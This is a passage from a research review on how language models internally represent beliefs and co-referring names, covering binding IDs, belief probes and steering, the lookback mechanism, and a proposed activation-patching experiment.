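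Other evidence comes from questions that require two steps of recall. To say where a novel's author was born, a model has to identify the author (the "bridge entity") and then recall the birthplace. According to *Hopping Too Late* (2024), lower layers identify the bridge entity and upper layers use it to find the answer. If the first step finishes too late, the remaining layers may no longer contain the second fact. The study tested this by copying vectors from later layers back into earlier ones, giving the model another chance to use them. *Before the Word* (2026) reports that this corrected up to 66% of the questions the model had got wrong.

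*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) places the transition from the first step to the second at layer 5 of the model it studied. The bridge entity had a high probability by that layer, and the probability of the final answer rose afterwards.

However, models resolve some descriptions more reliably than others. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) applied the Patchscopes method to Mistral 7B and recovered the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year, as in "the year Scarlett Johansson was born". Even when a model resolves a description, it may be unable to use the result in a further step. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) suggests that a vector suited to producing a name may be unsuitable for looking up another fact about the entity named.

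None of these studies appears to have placed the description under an attitude verb. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) varied the descriptions it gave three LLaMA-2 models, using alternatives such as "the country which does not have" a given city "as its capital", but these concern the facts rather than anyone's beliefs about them. The results therefore don't show whether a model resolves a description the same way after "Lois believes that".

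A researcher could use the Patchscopes method to test this with the example of Ann, who wrongly thinks that Alan Shepard was the first person in space. The researcher would take the vector at the end of "the first person in space" in a report of her belief and have the model generate a description from it. A description of Yuri Gagarin would mean that the model had resolved the phrase according to the facts, while a description of Shepard would mean that it had used Ann's view. The second result would be evidence that the model represents whom Ann has in mind, but not that it can keep apart two ways in which she identifies the same person.

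### How models bind people to facts about them

If a model does link a name to a believer, it has to record which name goes with which believer. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied a simpler version of this problem. In one of their texts, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To identify where Bob lives, a model has to connect him with Thailand rather than France.

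They found that models mark each pair with a binding ID, an internal label shared by the two members of the pair. The label is a vector that the model adds to the vectors for the person and the country:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

In pair k, f<sub>E</sub>(e) represents the person e and b<sub>E</sub>(k) is the label. The second equation does the same for the country a.

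To test this, Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples to estimate the difference between the labels of the first and second pairs. They then added the difference to the vector for France and subtracted it from the vector for Thailand, which should swap the countries' labels. LLaMA 30B now connected Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Its accuracy on the original facts fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the people's labels had the same effect, and swapping both sets restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

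The labels also worked across tasks. In a version with three people and three countries, where guessing would give 33% accuracy, labels from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% and labels from a task with biographies gave only 47%. Later, *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that position alone does not explain how they retrieve the right item, especially in the middle of a long list. The models also use what the paper calls lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

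Feng and Steinhardt's texts contain no belief reports, and nobody in them has two names. (When they write that a model "believes" a text, they mean that its answers agree with the text.) Their experiment shows one way a model could link "Superman" to Lois, by giving both the same label. But the same link could exist in "Lois photographed Superman", where substitution is valid, so the link alone does not represent how Lois identifies the man.

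A model that looks up facts partly by the words in the question could answer correctly without representing how the believer identifies someone. A question about Clark Kent may fail to match what the model stored under "Superman", whoever the believer is.

### Reading and steering a character's belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for beliefs in models' internal representations. In one of their stories, Noor fills a milk pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. They added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and trained probes to decide whether it was true according to Noor and whether it was true in the story.

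The probes read the outputs of attention heads, the separate parts of a layer that bring in information from other positions. Many heads in Mistral-7B contained information about what was true. Most heads contained no information about Noor's view, but a probe could classify it with over 80% accuracy from a group of heads in the middle layers.

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this information. They trained a further probe to separate the four combinations of Noor's view and the facts. This gave them a direction θ that stands for "true according to the character, but false in reality". While the model answered a question, they moved the output x of selected heads in that direction:

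$$x \;\rightarrow\; x + \alpha\sigma\theta$$

The number α sets the strength of the change, and σ is how much the head's output normally varies along θ. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about what the character believes. The last column counts a scenario only if the model answered both its true-belief and false-belief versions correctly.

| Model | Change to the heads | True belief | False belief | Both |
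|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B | Random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B | Direction θ | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | None | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Direction θ | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Mistral became much better at answering both versions. DeepSeek mostly made fewer errors on false beliefs but more on true ones, and its score for both versions was slightly lower than with a random direction. The intervention therefore clearly improved belief tracking on this task only in Mistral. When Zhu and colleagues used the same direction on questions about what a character would do, Mistral's accuracy on false-belief stories also rose, from 30% to 40%.

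*Agentic Large Language Models* cites experiments by Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues in which models' internal representations of other people's beliefs changed with the wording of the prompt, even when the wording should not have mattered. The representations were more reliable in larger and instruction-tuned models. *Mechanist* (2026) reports that a model used separate groups of attention heads to judge the facts and to judge another person's belief, and that adjusting these heads could steer the model towards either kind of judgment.

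Zhu and colleagues varied what a character believes but not how she identifies anything. In Noor's story, the pitcher is always called "the milk pitcher", and oat milk and almond milk are different things rather than two names for the same thing. Their probes return only "true" or "false", so they can't show whether the model stored Noor's belief with a particular name. None of this work appears to have varied the believer's way of identifying a person or thing.

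### The lookback mechanism

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model gets from a story to an answer about a character's belief. In the paper's example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. The model has to say what Bob believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if he has no belief about it.

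The researchers found a recurring process that they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of information. One copy, the address, stays at an earlier word alongside the payload, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later position. When the two copies match, attention brings the payload forward to that position. A cloakroom works in much the same way, with one copy of a number on the coat and the other in the owner's pocket.

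Attention carries out the matching. The weight that position t gives to an earlier position s depends on how well two vectors agree:

$$\alpha_{t \to s} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{(W_Q r_t)^\top (W_K r_s)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The vector r<sub>t</sub> contains the pointer and r<sub>s</sub> contains the address. The weight matrices W<sub>Q</sub> and W<sub>K</sub> convert these vectors so they can be compared, and d<sub>k</sub> is the number of dimensions in each converted vector.

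In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, the process runs as follows:

1. The model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each first. The IDs of the characters and containers are present at their own words in layers 20 to 34.
2. The model copies the IDs of Bob and the bottle to the word "beer". There they form an address, and the payload is the beer's own ID, "first drink". This information is in place in layers 33 to 38.
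3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle again. Copies of their IDs reach the last position of the prompt by layer 34 and form a pointer.
4. The pointer matches the address at "beer", so attention brings the ID "first drink" to the last position. Prakash and colleagues call this the binding lookback. The ID stays there until about layer 52.
5. "First drink" now serves as a pointer itself. Between layers 52 and 56, it leads attention back to "beer" and retrieves the word. This is the answer lookback.

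The researchers tested these steps with activation patching, which copies internal states from one run of a model into another. In one experiment, the first drink in the original story was beer and the second was coffee, and the answer was "coffee". In a partner story, the answer was "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the vector at the last position of the partner run into the original run. When they copied it after layer 56, the model always answered "tea", because the vector already contained the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", so the vector evidently represented "first drink" at those layers.

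*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) had already found ordering IDs in a small part of the vector space and shown that changing them alters which items a model connects. Prakash and colleagues extended this to beliefs that depend on what someone sees. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model creates another label at that sentence. A third lookback, between layers 24 and 31, uses this label to add Carla's actions to Bob's beliefs. The researchers could not determine exactly what this lookback retrieves, but it is probably Carla's ordering ID.

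The main experiments used 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The basic stories contain no false beliefs, because each character either knows what is in a container or has no belief about it. The binding and answer lookbacks might therefore work just as well for a question that isn't about belief, such as "What did Bob put in the bottle?" Prakash and colleagues also saw a similar sequence in Llama-3-70B-Instruct on Zhu and colleagues' stories, which do include false beliefs, but the information was in different parts of the vector space. They call this evidence preliminary.

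Each character and container has only one name in a story, so these experiments did not vary mode of presentation either. An ordering ID records the order in which things appear, not the words for them. If the model gave one ID to both Velka Tosh and Dessa Murn, the singer and baker who are the same woman, it might accept the swap for every believer. If it gave each name its own ID, it might reject the swap for all of them.

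The model could avoid both mistakes with another lookback that adds "Velka Tosh is Dessa Murn" to an informed character's beliefs, much as the existing lookback adds what Carla did. No one has tested whether models do this.

### A patching experiment with two names

Activation patching could help distinguish between the three possibilities. The original story would state that Velka Tosh and Dessa Murn are the same woman, and that Rusk and Pim each think the names belong to two different women. It would end: "Rusk believes that Velka Tosh sold the boat. Pim believes that Velka Tosh sold the boat." The model's task would be to determine, for each man, whether it follows that he believes Dessa Murn sold the boat. The instructions would require the de dicto reading, as in the behavioural test.

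Two partner stories each change one detail. In the name partner, the sentence reporting Pim's belief uses "Dessa Murn" instead of "Velka Tosh". In the knowledge partner, that sentence stays the same, but the story states that Pim knows both names belong to the same woman.

The researcher runs the model on the original story and a partner story, then copies the vectors for the words after "Pim believes that" from the partner run into the original run. They do this one layer at a time and ask the model about both men. The two names should have the same number of tokens so that the positions line up. Rusk's report comes before Pim's so that, in a GPT-style model, the copied vectors can't change the vectors in Rusk's report.

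The table shows the answers that each possibility predicts. "Follows" means that the model says the man believes Dessa Murn sold the boat.

| What the model stores | Original story | After copying from the name partner | After copying from the knowledge partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the woman | Follows for both men | No change | No change |
| The name, without a link to the believer | Does not follow for either man | Follows for both men | No change |
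| The name and its link to the believer | Does not follow for either man | Follows only for Pim | Follows only for Pim |

The knowledge partner is the more important comparison. Its report about Pim has the same words as the original, so any effect of copying must come from information the model has added to those words. If the answer about Pim changes, the vectors for his report must reflect what he knows about the two names.

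An intermediate result is also possible, in which copying from the name partner changes only the answer about Pim and copying from the knowledge partner changes nothing. The model would then have recorded which name occurred in whose report, but not whether the believer thinks the names refer to two people. It would make mistakes about any believer who knows that they refer to the same person.

Copying from the name partner in the first few layers provides little evidence, since it has almost the same effect as replacing the word in the text. The prediction for a shared representation applies only after the model has connected the two names. To find that point, a researcher could include an address for Dessa Murn in the story, hold the vectors for "Velka Tosh" fixed at successive layers, and test when the model can give her address.

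If copying from the knowledge partner has no effect, the model may still use the earlier sentence about what Pim knows to infer his view when it processes the question. The researcher should also copy the vectors for that sentence and for the question, separately and together. Prakash and colleagues had to copy both together to find their third lookback, because for several layers copying either alone had no effect. If only copying both changes the answer here, the model uses what Pim knows without storing it in the report of his belief.

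*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) uses a method that could check this result. It stops the question and answer positions from using one part of the text, then measures how far the log-probability of the model's original answer falls. A drop of more than 1, which makes the answer less than about 37% as probable as before, counts as critical. Hiding the sentence about Pim's knowledge should have a large effect if the model uses it only when processing the question, and a smaller one if the model's representation of the belief report already contains the needed information.

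Each copy should be repeated with "Pim helped Velka Tosh sell the boat", which stays true when another name for the same person replaces "Velka Tosh". Copying should not change the answer for this sentence, so a change would suggest that the procedure itself disrupts the model. If a model already treats every name swap as preserving truth, the test should use a different question, such as which name Pim would use for the seller, because the answer to the original question could stay the same even if the model's states still contained the name.

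For each layer, the score would be the proportion of story pairs in which the model gives the predicted answer:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer after copying}_i = \text{predicted answer}_i]$$

With 80 pairs, as in the experiments by Prakash and colleagues, a score of 50% would have a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large effect but not to compare neighbouring layers closely. The experiment requires access to a model's internal states, so outside researchers would have to use open-weight models. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B would be suitable, since *Beyond Belief Nesting* has already applied patching and the hiding method to both.
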